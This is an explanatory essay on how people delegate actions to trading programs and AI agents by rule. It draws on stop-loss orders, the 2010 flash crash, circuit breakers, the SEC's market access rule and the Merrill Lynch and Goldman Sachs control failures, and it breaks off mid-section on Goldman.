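# Who decides when people delegate to machines by rule: algorithmic trading failures, trading controls and AI agents

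## What it means to delegate by rule

Conditional delegation means authorising a machine in advance to act whenever stated conditions hold. A householder might set a thermostat, a bank customer might arrange for money to be moved when a balance drops below a set amount, and an investor might place an order to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. The condition that makes the machine act is called the trigger. People delegate this way because they cannot watch all day, or because the machine works too fast for anyone to approve each action. In either case, no person makes a decision at the moment the machine acts.

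Traders in financial markets have delegated in this way for decades. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, describes professional trading without computer algorithms as an exception nowadays. More recently, people have begun to give similar standing authority to AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a brokerage connection or a command line. After a failure, people want to know who decided on the act that did the damage, and what could have limited the damage. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work, and that transfer makes both questions hard to answer.

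The phrase "conditional delegation" has an earlier, narrower use. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) had people write keyword rules to select the online comments on which they would trust an AI model to flag abuse. The model had no effect on other comments. In an experiment with 240 crowdworkers, the rules made the model's flags more precise than when it worked alone. But when the model had been trained on a different kind of data, the improvement was too small to beat keyword filters that used no model.

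### Four points at which a person can decide

Someone writes the rule, specifying what triggers the action and as much of the action itself as they choose. Someone sets limits, such as a cap on the money at stake, and this is often a different person, such as a broker or an employer. Someone may have to approve each action before it takes effect, and someone may be able to stop the machine while it is running.

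People write rules and limits in advance, without knowing what the circumstances will be. Economists call this problem incomplete contracting. No contract can list every contingency, so much depends on who has the right to decide when an unlisted one arises. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this point to AI systems that advise managers.

A person who approves an action can see its circumstances, but approval is slow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends that people decide at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), which grades how much autonomy an organisation permits, describes this shift as a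 transfer of control "from runtime supervision to upfront governance". Ordinary users seem to make similar distinctions. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI should do and where authority over consequential decisions should stay.

Approval can also involve less of a decision than it seems to. If a program has picked the share, the price and the moment, and a trader clicks "yes", the trader has decided only that a finished proposal may go ahead. ESMA notes, in setting out what counts as algorithmic trading, that an algorithm has still set the order's parameters, such as its timing, price and quantity, even when a trader clicks to approve it. *Behavioural feasible set* draws here on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguished formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to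 whoever controls information and initiative.

### Orders, brokers and what an order leaves open

On a stock market, the bid is the highest price anyone is currently willing to pay for a share, and the offer (or ask) is the lowest price at which anyone will sell. The offer is almost always higher than the bid. Market makers, firms that stand ready both to buy and to sell, earn their money from the gap, according to *Spread*, a glossary page from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

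A market order is an instruction to buy or sell immediately at the best available price. The trade is nearly certain to happen, but the price is not guaranteed, and a large order can use up all the shares on offer at one price and continue at a worse one. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, so it may not result in a trade. For example, a buyer with a $10 limit pays $10 or less, or does not buy.

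Large orders leave more choices to the machine. A pension fund that offered 500,000 shares all at once would drive down the price it received, so it uses a program to sell them in small lots. The full order is called the parent order, and the lots are called child orders. The fund chooses which stock to sell and how many shares. The program sets the time and size of each child order, and often its price. The choices that an instruction leaves to the machine are the machine's discretion.

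Most investors reach an exchange through a broker, who either sends their orders on or lets their programs trade over the broker's connection. The trader, the broker and the exchange can therefore each apply the same check to an order, and FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, explains why all three should. A trader limits order size to stay within the trader's own appetite for risk, a broker does so to hold a customer to limits agreed after a risk review, and an exchange does so to keep an oversized order from distorting prices for everybody.

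### A stop-loss at $90

Suppose an investor owns 1,000 shares that she bought at $100 each. The price has fallen to $95, and she wants to sell if it falls much further, so she places a stop order, also known as a stop-loss, at $90. The SEC's investor bulletin *Understanding Order Types* describes how a stop order becomes a market order once the share reaches the stop price. She marks the order good-til-cancelled because a day order would lapse at the close. The stock closes at $95. That evening the company announces very bad results, and the first trade next morning is at $60.

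A trade at $60 is below the $90 trigger, so the broker must promptly sell all the shares at whatever buyers will pay, which is about $60. The owner receives roughly $60,000 for shares that cost her $100,000, a loss of about $40,000. If the price had fallen gradually through $90, she would have lost about $10,000.

The owner chose the share, the quantity, the trigger and the type of order. The $60 price came from the buyers who happened to be there, and neither she nor any machine chose it. The stop order left the price open without giving the broker's system any real discretion over it. Whether or not she thought of it in these terms, the owner had chosen an order that could be filled at any price.

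If she instead uses a stop-limit order with the same stop price and a limit of $88, the trigger still fires at $60, but the order becomes a limit order to sell at $88 or higher. Nobody will pay $88, so nothing sells. She still owns 1,000 shares, now worth $60,000, and on paper she is down the same $40,000. If the price climbs back to $88 while the order is still active, she sells and loses $12,000. If it falls to $40, her loss grows to $60,000. The limit prevents a sale at $60, but it also means she may not sell at all.

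The better order for her depends on what the price does next, which she cannot know when she places the order. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-19*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, warns that a brief plunge can trigger a stop order and cause a sale at a poor price, even if the price recovers the same day. It recommends limit orders for customers who care more about the price than about an immediate sale. The notice also warns that when a steep fall triggers many sell stops, the resulting sales can push the price down further.

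Other people also helped set her rule. According to the SEC's bulletin, some trading venues and firms treat a stop price as reached only when a sale takes place at that price, while others use quotations. If the bid touches $90 but the last sale was at $91, a firm that uses quotations sells and one that uses sales waits. FINRA lets its member firms call an order a "stop order" only if an actual transaction triggers it, and requires them to disclose any other trigger and give the order a different name. It has also suggested that brokers make the stop-limit order the default, so that a customer who wants a stop order with no price floor has to select it. The broker would then be choosing the order type for every customer who didn't consider the other options.

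### Controls around a rule

A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can reject an order before it reaches the market. A familiar example is a maximum order size, which catches a trader who types an extra zero. A price tolerance check rejects an order priced too far from the current market. A hard block is a rejection that the user cannot override, while a soft block is a warning that the user can dismiss. Under ESMA's standard, a trader should not be able to get around a hard block even by splitting the order into smaller ones.

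An aggregate limit caps total exposure or activity rather than the size of each act. If a program splits a parent order to sell 10,000 shares into child orders of 100, and a fault keeps it selling after the hundredth, every surplus order will still pass a 100-share size check. Only a check that adds up the orders will catch the fault, so ESMA expects firms to compare the cumulative volume of child orders with the parent order. FIA describes a similar cap on the position a trading system can build up within a day. That calculation should include orders still waiting in the market, because they may all fill.

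Human approval means that a person must agree to each act before it takes effect. Under human monitoring, acts go ahead without approval while a person watches and can intervene. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank agents by the role left to the user. Agents have the most autonomy when the user is an observer, and one level less when the user is an approver. They regard the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

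A kill switch cancels a system's outstanding orders or halts its activity at once. The term in European law is "kill functionality". FIA considers it a last resort and notes that some versions still let through orders that reduce risk. A circuit breaker is a pause in trading that the market imposes when prices move too far. In the United States, a one-day fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index stops all stock trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes after 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Individual shares also have their own price bands. These bands would not have helped the owner with the stop at $90, because her share fell overnight, and the bands apply only during trading hours and follow the average price of the previous five minutes.

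### Harm and the time it takes to stop it

Monitoring and kill switches come into play only once something has started to go wrong. How much damage has built up by then follows a rough relation:

harm before the stop ≈ rate of harm × (time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act)

Engineers who run large computer services measure the same intervals. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* defines the time to detect as the time from the start of the impact until an operator can see the incident. An engineering guide from Google Cloud gives the example of a team so overloaded by noisy alerts that it takes 30 minutes longer to detect a failure.

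Suppose a faulty program loses $2,000 a second, and its operators need one minute to notice, three to work out what is happening and one to shut it down. They would lose $600,000 in those five minutes. An instant kill switch would remove only the last minute, saving $120,000. If the operators took 30 minutes longer to notice, they would lose another $3.6 million. An aggregate limit that halted the program at a loss of $50,000 would take effect after 25 seconds, even if nobody was watching.

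The relation is only approximate. The rate of harm can change, since a program that keeps selling into a falling market loses more on each sale. A single enormous order can do all its damage instantly, before a human monitor can intervene. The relation also covers only harm up to the stop, and a firm left with unwanted shares may lose more while selling them.

### Fixed rules and interpreted instructions

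The stop order is a fixed rule, which means its response to given inputs is set in advance. The owner could have worked out by hand what would happen at $60, though she may not have done so. A fixed rule can also do something none of its programmers intended, but anyone who tested it on the right inputs beforehand would have found out.

Suppose she instead tells an AI agent to sell her shares if things start to look bad. The agent has to interpret those words when it acts. Nobody has specified what counts as bad, whether to sell all 1,000 shares or 300, or whether to use a market order or a limit order. The agent therefore has far more discretion than a program that splits a parent order into smaller orders.

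Armesto and Kolb (2026) give a plainer example in *Toward a Science of Intent*. "Notify the customer" could mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking for approval. They observe that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of individual actions. For AI agents, they propose doing the same with a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that someone has authorised beforehand. For an agent that rebooks business travel, the envelope might cover domestic trips in the same cabin with a fare increase of up to $200. The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and refers the matter to a person or does nothing outside it. When the agent can only estimate whether an action fits, the probability that it fits must be higher for more severe actions, so placing a hold on a fare requires less certainty than buying the ticket.

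Drawing the boundary is harder than the example suggests. Steps that are harmless one by one can be forbidden in combination. For example, an employee may be allowed to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, but not to do both for the same payment. The boundary may also move when someone rewords the instruction without changing its meaning, a problem that a stop price of $90 does not have. Armesto and Kolb suggest measuring how much of the envelope stays the same after such rewording. Their paper offers definitions and proposed tests but no results, so it does not show how often an agent's boundaries shift in practice.

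Many systems combine the two kinds of instruction. ESMA describes firms in which advanced AI generates the signal to trade and a conventional algorithm turns the signal into orders, often with no human intervention. In another arrangement, an AI agent interprets its user's wishes and the broker's system applies fixed limits to the agent's orders. A limit that rejects any sale of more than 1,000 shares applies however the agent has interpreted the user's instructions, but it does not prevent the agent from selling exactly 1,000 shares on a bad morning when the user would not have sold.

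## The crash of 6 May 2010 and a selling rule with no price limit

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indexes fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what became known as the flash crash. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest that day and closed down 348. In a joint report dated September 2010, the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, attributed much of the fall to one very large sale by a program that had followed its instructions. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited text of the report's summary.

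### The order

The seller, a mutual fund company, wanted protection in case the shares it owned lost value, so it decided to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, gives its size as $50 multiplied by the index. Anyone who has sold E-minis gains when the index falls, which offsets losses on shares. The regulators did not name the company. MarketWatch reported that many people blamed Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets.

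The company could have hired an intermediary, entered the orders by hand, or used a program based on price, time or volume. It chose a program based only on volume, which was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the trading in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The instruction included no minimum price or duration for the sale.

A percentage-of-volume rule makes sense because a seller who makes up a small, steady share of the market is less likely to push the price down, and a busy market can usually absorb more. But the rule relies on volume as a sign that buyers are present. Within the previous 12 months, the same company had made a sale at least as large using manual trading and several programs that factored in price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, while the same number took about 20 minutes on 6 May.

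Buyers were already scarce when the program started at 2:32 p.m. New York time. Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled markets all day. Buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

### How the rule fed on volume

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade at great speed and rarely hold much for long, probably bought many of the first contracts. They built up a combined position of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, many of them with one another. Each trade added to the volume, and the selling program sold faster as volume rose.

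The table shows the mechanism with invented figures. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands ten times within the same minute, counting the first sale.

| Minute (illustrative) | Volume in the previous minute | Program sells 9% of it | Volume from those contracts changing hands | Other trading | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
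| 1 | 10,000 | 900 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 19,000 | 1,710 | 17,100 | 10,000 | 27,100 |
| 3 | 27,100 | 2,439 | 24,390 | 10,000 | 34,390 |
| 4 | 34,390 | 3,095 | 30,951 | 10,000 | 40,951 |

By the fourth minute the program is selling more than three times as fast as in the first, although no new buyer has arrived. If B is the other trading and m is the number of times each contract changes hands, the volume V in minute t is:

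V(t) = B + 0.09 × m × V(t − 1)

When contracts go straight to buyers who keep them, m is 1 and volume settles at about 11,000 a minute. When m is 5, it settles at about 18,000, and when m is 10, it keeps climbing towards 100,000. Above roughly 11, volume grows without limit. The same 9% rule can therefore be harmless or drive volume up indefinitely, depending on how other traders behave, which the seller could not know when it chose the figure.

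In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The joint report calls this a "hot-potato" effect. Waiting buy orders shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell 1.7% in about 15 seconds. The price fell more than 5% between 2:41 and its low.

The program sold fastest during the recovery, when there were buyers to absorb its selling. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45, or roughly 2,700 a minute. It sold the remaining 40,000 by about 2:51, at roughly 7,000 a minute, while prices were rising. Heavy selling was damaging earlier, when volume was high but few traders wanted to keep what they bought.

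### A five-second pause and a second crisis

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, called Stop Logic, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, it detects when stop orders would trigger one another and move the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points either way. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, as it does at the start of each day. Some of the selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

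Both the regulators and the exchange credited the pause. The timing supports them, though a single episode cannot show what the price would have done without the pause. Five seconds is long enough for programs to submit new orders and for an auction to gather them at one price, but too short for a committee to meet or a fund manager to reconsider a hedge.

A separate crisis in individual shares began at about the time the futures stopped falling. Many market makers had set their programs to stop and call in a person when prices moved suddenly. Those people had to work out whether the prices were errors, whether exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about. Some market makers offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number left the market. Others traded by hand, but could follow only some of their usual shares while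 volume rose nearly tenfold.

Customers' orders kept arriving. Many were stop-loss orders, like the one at $90 in the earlier example, that the fall had triggered. Some orders could be matched only with stub quotes, which are prices far from the market that a market maker posts to satisfy a duty to quote and does not expect anyone to use. Some trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

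Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA chose that 60% threshold and agreed to cancel all of these trades. The threshold left some customers with heavy losses. If a share had stood at $100 at 2:40, a customer who sold it at $35 got it back, while one who sold at $45 did not. Trading firms told the regulators that uncertainty about which trades would be cancelled had made them less willing to trade, and in September 2010 the SEC approved clearer standards for cancellations.

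Pauses had opposite effects in the two crises. The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers at the same time and then let both return at once. The market makers' pauses removed likely buyers while sell orders kept arriving. Each firm had a good reason to stop, but so many stopped at once that some shares had no real buyers left.

### The dispute over causes

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, replied to the joint report on the day it came out. CME said the seller's orders were legitimate and consistent with market practice, and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. In the three and a half minutes before the low, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales. It sold more than half of its contracts as the market rose.

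These figures weaken any claim that one seller overwhelmed the market, but they fit the feedback account better than they first appear to. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will sell less than 9% of the current minute's volume whenever volume is rising. In the first row of the table, its 900 contracts are only 4.7% of the minute's trading. Total volume also counts a contract again each time fast traders resell it, which lowers the program's share further.

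The program's share is larger when measured by net selling, which excludes those repeat trades. Between 2:32 and 2:45, all the "fundamental" sellers, those reducing their holdings rather than trading in and out, sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. The program sold 35,000, which was about two-fifths of that selling and more than the gap between the two sides. If the program had not sold and everyone else had traded the same way, fundamental buying and selling would have been roughly in balance. Others would probably have traded differently in a calmer market, so this is only a rough guide to the program's share of the blame.

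CME Group also said that its limits on order size and its price checks had worked as designed that day. That is easy to believe, because the program sent its orders in small quantities, so a check on each child order had nothing to catch. The danger came from how quickly the program sold the parent order as a whole.

High-frequency traders were the other early suspects. Kirilenko and colleagues used the exchange's records of every E-mini trade over four days, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders by their behaviour on 3–5 May, so that conduct during the crash could not affect the label. They measured, second by second, how these firms' holdings moved with the price, and found that the pattern did not change significantly as the price fell. The firms' combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts during the four days, and a sale of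 75,000 was far more than they were willing to absorb.

According to that finding, the firms did not suddenly change their behaviour, but their normal behaviour could still have done harm. It was normal for them to sell 2,000 contracts quickly to get back to a small holding, and on 6 May this selling coincided with further large price falls. The study describes how prices and holdings moved together and does not try to establish which caused which. It is also not an independent check on the regulators, because their joint report drew on an early version of it and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

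Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer a different mechanism. Normally, when E-minis become cheap compared with the shares in the index, arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares, which brings buyers into the futures market. Menkveld and Yueshen find suggestive evidence that this link broke down, leaving the seller to rely on buyers in the futures market alone, at a high cost. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen also found that half of the program's sell orders were limit orders. So "without regard to price" describes the instruction for the parent order, not every child order the program split it into. A limit on one child order does not protect the seller if the program can set the next limit lower.

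Five years after the crash, US authorities charged a trader whom the joint report's summary does not mention. CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, of manipulation that contributed to the conditions behind the crash. He used spoofing, which is placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. In the settlement announced by CFTC (2016), he admitted manipulating the E-mini price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. He also pleaded guilty to criminal charges of spoofing and wire fraud. In January 2020, after prosecutors praised his cooperation, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

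Sarao had also delegated by rule. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes a program that he switched on and off by clicking a button. It placed four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them within about half a second whenever the market moved, so they almost never traded. Many other firms' programs used the balance of buy and sell orders as a signal, and his orders made that signal false.

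On 6 May the program ran for more than four hours and 25 minutes in total. The program's orders made up 20–29% of all the sell orders waiting in the market, according to Hedgeweek's summary of the court's findings. Sarao made about $879,000 that day, according to the criminal complaint in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*.

These orders may have driven buyers away, but he cancelled them at 2:40 New York time, a minute before the steepest part of the fall. He switched the program on 3,653 times over about five years, and the market crashed like this only once. The findings come from a settlement he agreed to, so no trial tested how much he contributed.

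CME Group (2015) responded to the charges by repeating that the futures market had not caused the crash, a view it has an obvious interest in holding. The CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, had concluded from the joint report that "there was no one culprit". That still seems right. Nervous investors, a sell order with no price limit and fast traders unwilling to take much risk all played a part, and Sarao probably made things somewhat worse.

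### Circuit breakers after the crash

The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but the crash did not trigger them. The Dow was down 9.16% at 2:47 p.m., and the chair of the SEC told Congress that month that this was not enough to trigger a halt. The SEC then approved new exchange rules for pausing trading in single shares, and in November it adopted a rule on the checks brokers must make before orders reach a market.

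The first version began in June 2010 with the companies in the S&P 500. It stopped trading in a share for five minutes if the price changed by 10% within five minutes. This kind of pause begins only after a bad trade has happened, so the regulators considered price bands, which reject trades outside a set range while allowing others to continue.

Price bands replaced the single-share pauses from 2013. For most large companies, the band during most of the day is 5% either side of the recent average price. If the market in a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The market-wide rule changed in the same year. Its first halt had required a 10% fall in the Dow. The thresholds are now 7% for the first halt and 13% for the second.

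On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, the Dow lost more than 1,000 points within minutes of opening. The S&P 500 did not fall the 7% needed to halt the whole market, but the price bands set off nearly 1,300 pauses in fewer than 500 shares and funds. Exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share, did especially badly. A market maker values such a fund from the shares it holds, and reduces risk by trading those shares. With many of them paused or not yet open, some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. Some reopened only to pause again. The bands blocked penny trades, but pausing securities one at a time disrupted the links between them, much as the market makers' separate pauses had in 2010. Exchanges later changed how they reopen a share after a pause.

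As the pandemic spread in March 2020, the S&P 500 fell to the first threshold for a market-wide halt on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, and trading stopped each time. The five-second pause seemed to have turned prices round, but these halts did not. The index closed about 9.5% down on 12 March and about 12% down on 16 March. These losses do not mean the halts failed, because investors had real bad news to absorb and a halt should not prevent prices from reflecting it. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later judged that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But its members included the exchanges that operate the halts, and nobody could see how the same four days would have gone without them.

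Economists have argued that trading halts can either help or hurt. Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein argued in 1991 that buyers stay away from a crash partly because they cannot tell what price they will get, and that a halt can bring them back by giving them time to find out. This closely matches what happened in the E-mini. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that the prospect of a halt can also add to the selling, because traders who fear being trapped sell early and push the price towards the level that triggers a halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

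In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, investors had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, and the authorities then suspended the rule.

The evidence favours short pauses that apply to closely linked markets at the same time, with thresholds far enough apart that the first pause does not make traders rush to sell before the second. Proposed market-wide kill switches for AI trading have the same problem of traders rushing to get out before trading stops.

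### What the seller had decided

People at the fund company decided to hedge, and they chose the number of contracts, the afternoon, the program and the 9% rate. They also decided, whether or not anyone discussed it, that the program could sell at any price and as fast as volume allowed. The program set the timing and size of each child order, and it could keep selling without approval from anyone at the company, even at 2:45, when prices were lowest.

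The selling rule had no price limit and no time limit. A time limit would have helped. If the program had spread the sale evenly from 2:32 until the stock market closed at 4:00, it would have sold about 850 contracts a minute, less than a third of its actual pace before the low. But it would still have sold into a market with no buyers, and it would have sold just as slowly during the recovery, when buyers were plentiful.

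The lack of a price condition mattered more, because such a condition would have distinguished those two situations. The E-mini lost about 3% between 2:41 and the end of 2:44. An instruction to stop selling once the price was 2% below its level at the start would have halted the program, the largest seller, before the final plunge, though other sellers might still have caused a sharp fall.

The price condition has a drawback, as the stop-limit order did for the owner of 1,000 shares. If the market had kept falling, the company would have been left without more than half of the hedge it wanted, about $2.2 billion. Someone watching the market would then have had to decide whether to accept a lower price or carry the risk. On 6 May nobody had to make that decision, because the instruction already allowed sales at any price.

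## The US market access rule

The SEC proposed the market access rule, formally Rule 15c3-5, on 26 January 2010, more than three months before the flash crash, although news reports often link the two. The rule requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach a market. The SEC was mainly worried that some traders were sending orders to exchanges in a broker's name without the broker checking them. The rule covers securities, so it would not have applied to the mutual fund company's sale of E-mini futures, which the CFTC regulates.

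### Trading in a broker's name

Only registered brokers and dealers can be members of a US stock exchange, so everyone else has to trade through a member. Each order carries an identifier that shows the exchange which broker it came from, and that broker is legally responsible for it. By 2010 many brokers were letting hedge funds and other fast traders use their identifiers. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule that November, describes how this worked.

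With direct market access, a customer's orders pass through the broker's systems on the way to the exchange, while sponsored access bypasses those systems. Some sponsored orders reached the exchange without any checks, an arrangement known as "unfiltered" or "naked" access. A broker that allowed this might not know what its customer was trading and had no way to stop it. Some brokers took the customer's word that suitable controls were in place.

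Customers liked sponsored access because it was faster and cheaper and kept their strategies confidential. To illustrate the danger, the SEC imagined a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would enter 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The loss would be smaller, since the shares would still be worth something, but the broker would bear the immediate financial risk of every order.

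### What brokers must do

The rule applies to any broker with access to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a private venue that also matches buyers with sellers. It covers the broker's own trading and its customers' orders, whether a person, a program or an AI agent produced them.

The broker must set an aggregate credit limit for each customer and an aggregate capital limit for its own trading, and must reject any order that would exceed either. It is supposed to base each customer's limit on the customer's finances and trading patterns, and to add narrower limits for particular shares or industries where appropriate.

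The broker must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or because they seem to duplicate earlier orders. One of the SEC's examples is a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. The broker can test orders one at a time or over a short period. Testing over a period allows it to catch a burst of orders that look harmless individually.

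Aggregate limits count orders when a customer enters them, before they trade. The SEC rejected one commenter's request to count only completed trades, because a fast program can build up a large exposure before anyone has added up its trades. For strategies in which few orders trade, a broker can count waiting orders at a discount if its models show that only a fraction are likely to be filled, but it must keep checking that the models are accurate.

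Other controls enforce existing regulations. For example, the broker must block orders in securities that a customer may not trade, restrict its trading systems to people it has approved, and send its surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

All these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Only the broker can decide to raise a customer's limit during the day. It can buy software from another company or use an exchange's checks, as long as the supplier is independent of the customer and only the broker can adjust the settings. Customers may impose tighter limits on themselves, but the broker cannot rely on these, because the SEC did not want customers to "police themselves".

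The rule makes an exception for customers that are themselves registered brokers. A small broker may send its clients' orders through a larger one that sees only their combined trading. The small broker knows the clients, so it is better placed to spot insider trading or to know which shares a client may not buy. The larger broker can assign such regulatory checks to the small broker by written contract, but it must keep reviewing how well the small broker performs them and remains responsible for them. It cannot assign the credit limits or the checks for mistaken orders. SEC staff added in 2014 that the customer must not be trading for its own account, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*.

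The broker must review its controls at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Several commenters wanted a risk or compliance officer to sign instead, but the SEC kept the duty with the chief executive.

### How one order passes through the checks

In this example, a broker gives a hedge fund $2 million of credit for the day, which covers both completed purchases and unfilled orders. The fund has already used $1,960,000 of it when its program sends an order to buy 1,000 shares at up to $50.20 each. The shares are trading at $50. All the limits in the table are invented.

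| Check | Limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted securities | Not on the fund's restricted list | Not on the list | Pass |
| Size | 10,000 shares | 1,000 shares | Pass |
| Value | $500,000 | $50,200 | Pass |
| Price | Within 5% of the market | 0.4% above the market | Pass |
| Duplicates | Five identical orders a second | First of its kind | Pass |
| Aggregate credit | $2,000,000 | Would bring the total to $2,010,200 | Reject |

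The order would have gone through earlier in the day, and it fails only because of what the fund had already done.

If a fault made the program send this order twice a second from the start of the day, every copy would pass the first five checks. The aggregate check would accept 39 orders, worth $1,957,800 in total, and reject the fortieth about 20 seconds after the fault began. Without that check, five minutes of the same fault would produce 600 orders worth about $30 million.

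Discounting weakens this protection. If the broker counted waiting orders at a tenth of their value, the program could have 398 waiting before it reached the limit, and they would cost about $20 million if they all traded.

A customer may also trade on several exchanges, each of which sees only its own orders. The SEC lets brokers divide the customer's credit limit among them. A customer with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges could have $200,000 at each. This keeps the total within $1 million, but the broker cannot use credit left at one exchange to justify raising the limit at another.

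### Merrill Lynch's limits

A limit has no effect if it is too high for any likely mistake to reach. *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a post on the securities law blog SEC Actions, reports that Merrill Lynch had hard blocks based on an order's share quantity, value and limit price, and another for duplicates. Senior managers of the business units chose many of the thresholds. In the unit that traded shares for institutions, the value limit for most orders was $250 million, and the share limit ranged from 5 million to 25 million per order.

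Merrill Lynch capped orders for one stock at 5 million shares, although the stock traded only about 79,000 shares a day, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). A single order could therefore have equaled more than 60 days of trading. The SEC found that the firm had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014.

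In September 2012 a customer asked the firm to trade 200,000 shares of Tyco over a day. A trader sent the whole order for immediate execution, and the price rose 4% in less than two seconds. In April 2013 the firm used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell more than 99% in less than two seconds.

Bats, NYSE and Nasdaq's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016) describes a third error, on 17 May 2013. With less than a minute of trading left, a trader entered a market order to sell 400,000 shares of Anadarko Petroleum, about 12% of an average day's volume. The trader worried that part of the order was stuck in the firm's system, so they entered a second order for 150,000 shares and set an algorithm to sell them aggressively. In the last second of the day, the price fell from $90.24 to one cent. The exchanges later cancelled every trade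 at or below $87.56.

All of these orders were far below 5 million shares. After the SEC began investigating, Merrill Lynch cut some of its 25-million-share limits to 50,000. The lower limit would stop a large order sent in one piece, but not one that a program splits into small child orders and sells too quickly, as happened in the flash crash. The Tyco customer's instruction was reasonable, but the firm carried it out too fast. A check on limit prices would not have stopped the 400,000-share Anadarko order, because it was a market order and had no limit price.

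According to SEC Actions, Merrill Lynch's reviews of its controls found that the checks were working as expected but did not consider whether the limits were too high. The firm had reason to question the limits, because between July 2011 and October 2014 it filed more than 200 petitions with the exchanges over clearly erroneous trades. The SEC also found that the firm had broken the requirement for chief executive certifications in 2013 and 2014. Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million to the SEC and $3 million to the exchanges, without admitting or denying the findings.

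### The block that Goldman Sachs lifted

At Goldman Sachs, an automatic block worked, but an employee then lifted it. One of the firm's systems matched customers' options orders with trades that Goldman itself might be willing to make. These potential trades were supposed to stay inside the system unless it found a match. On 20 August 2013, after the firm introduced new software, a configuration error turned them into live orders, all priced at $1. SEC (2015) found that the firm sent about 16,000 of these orders to options exchanges in less than an hour.

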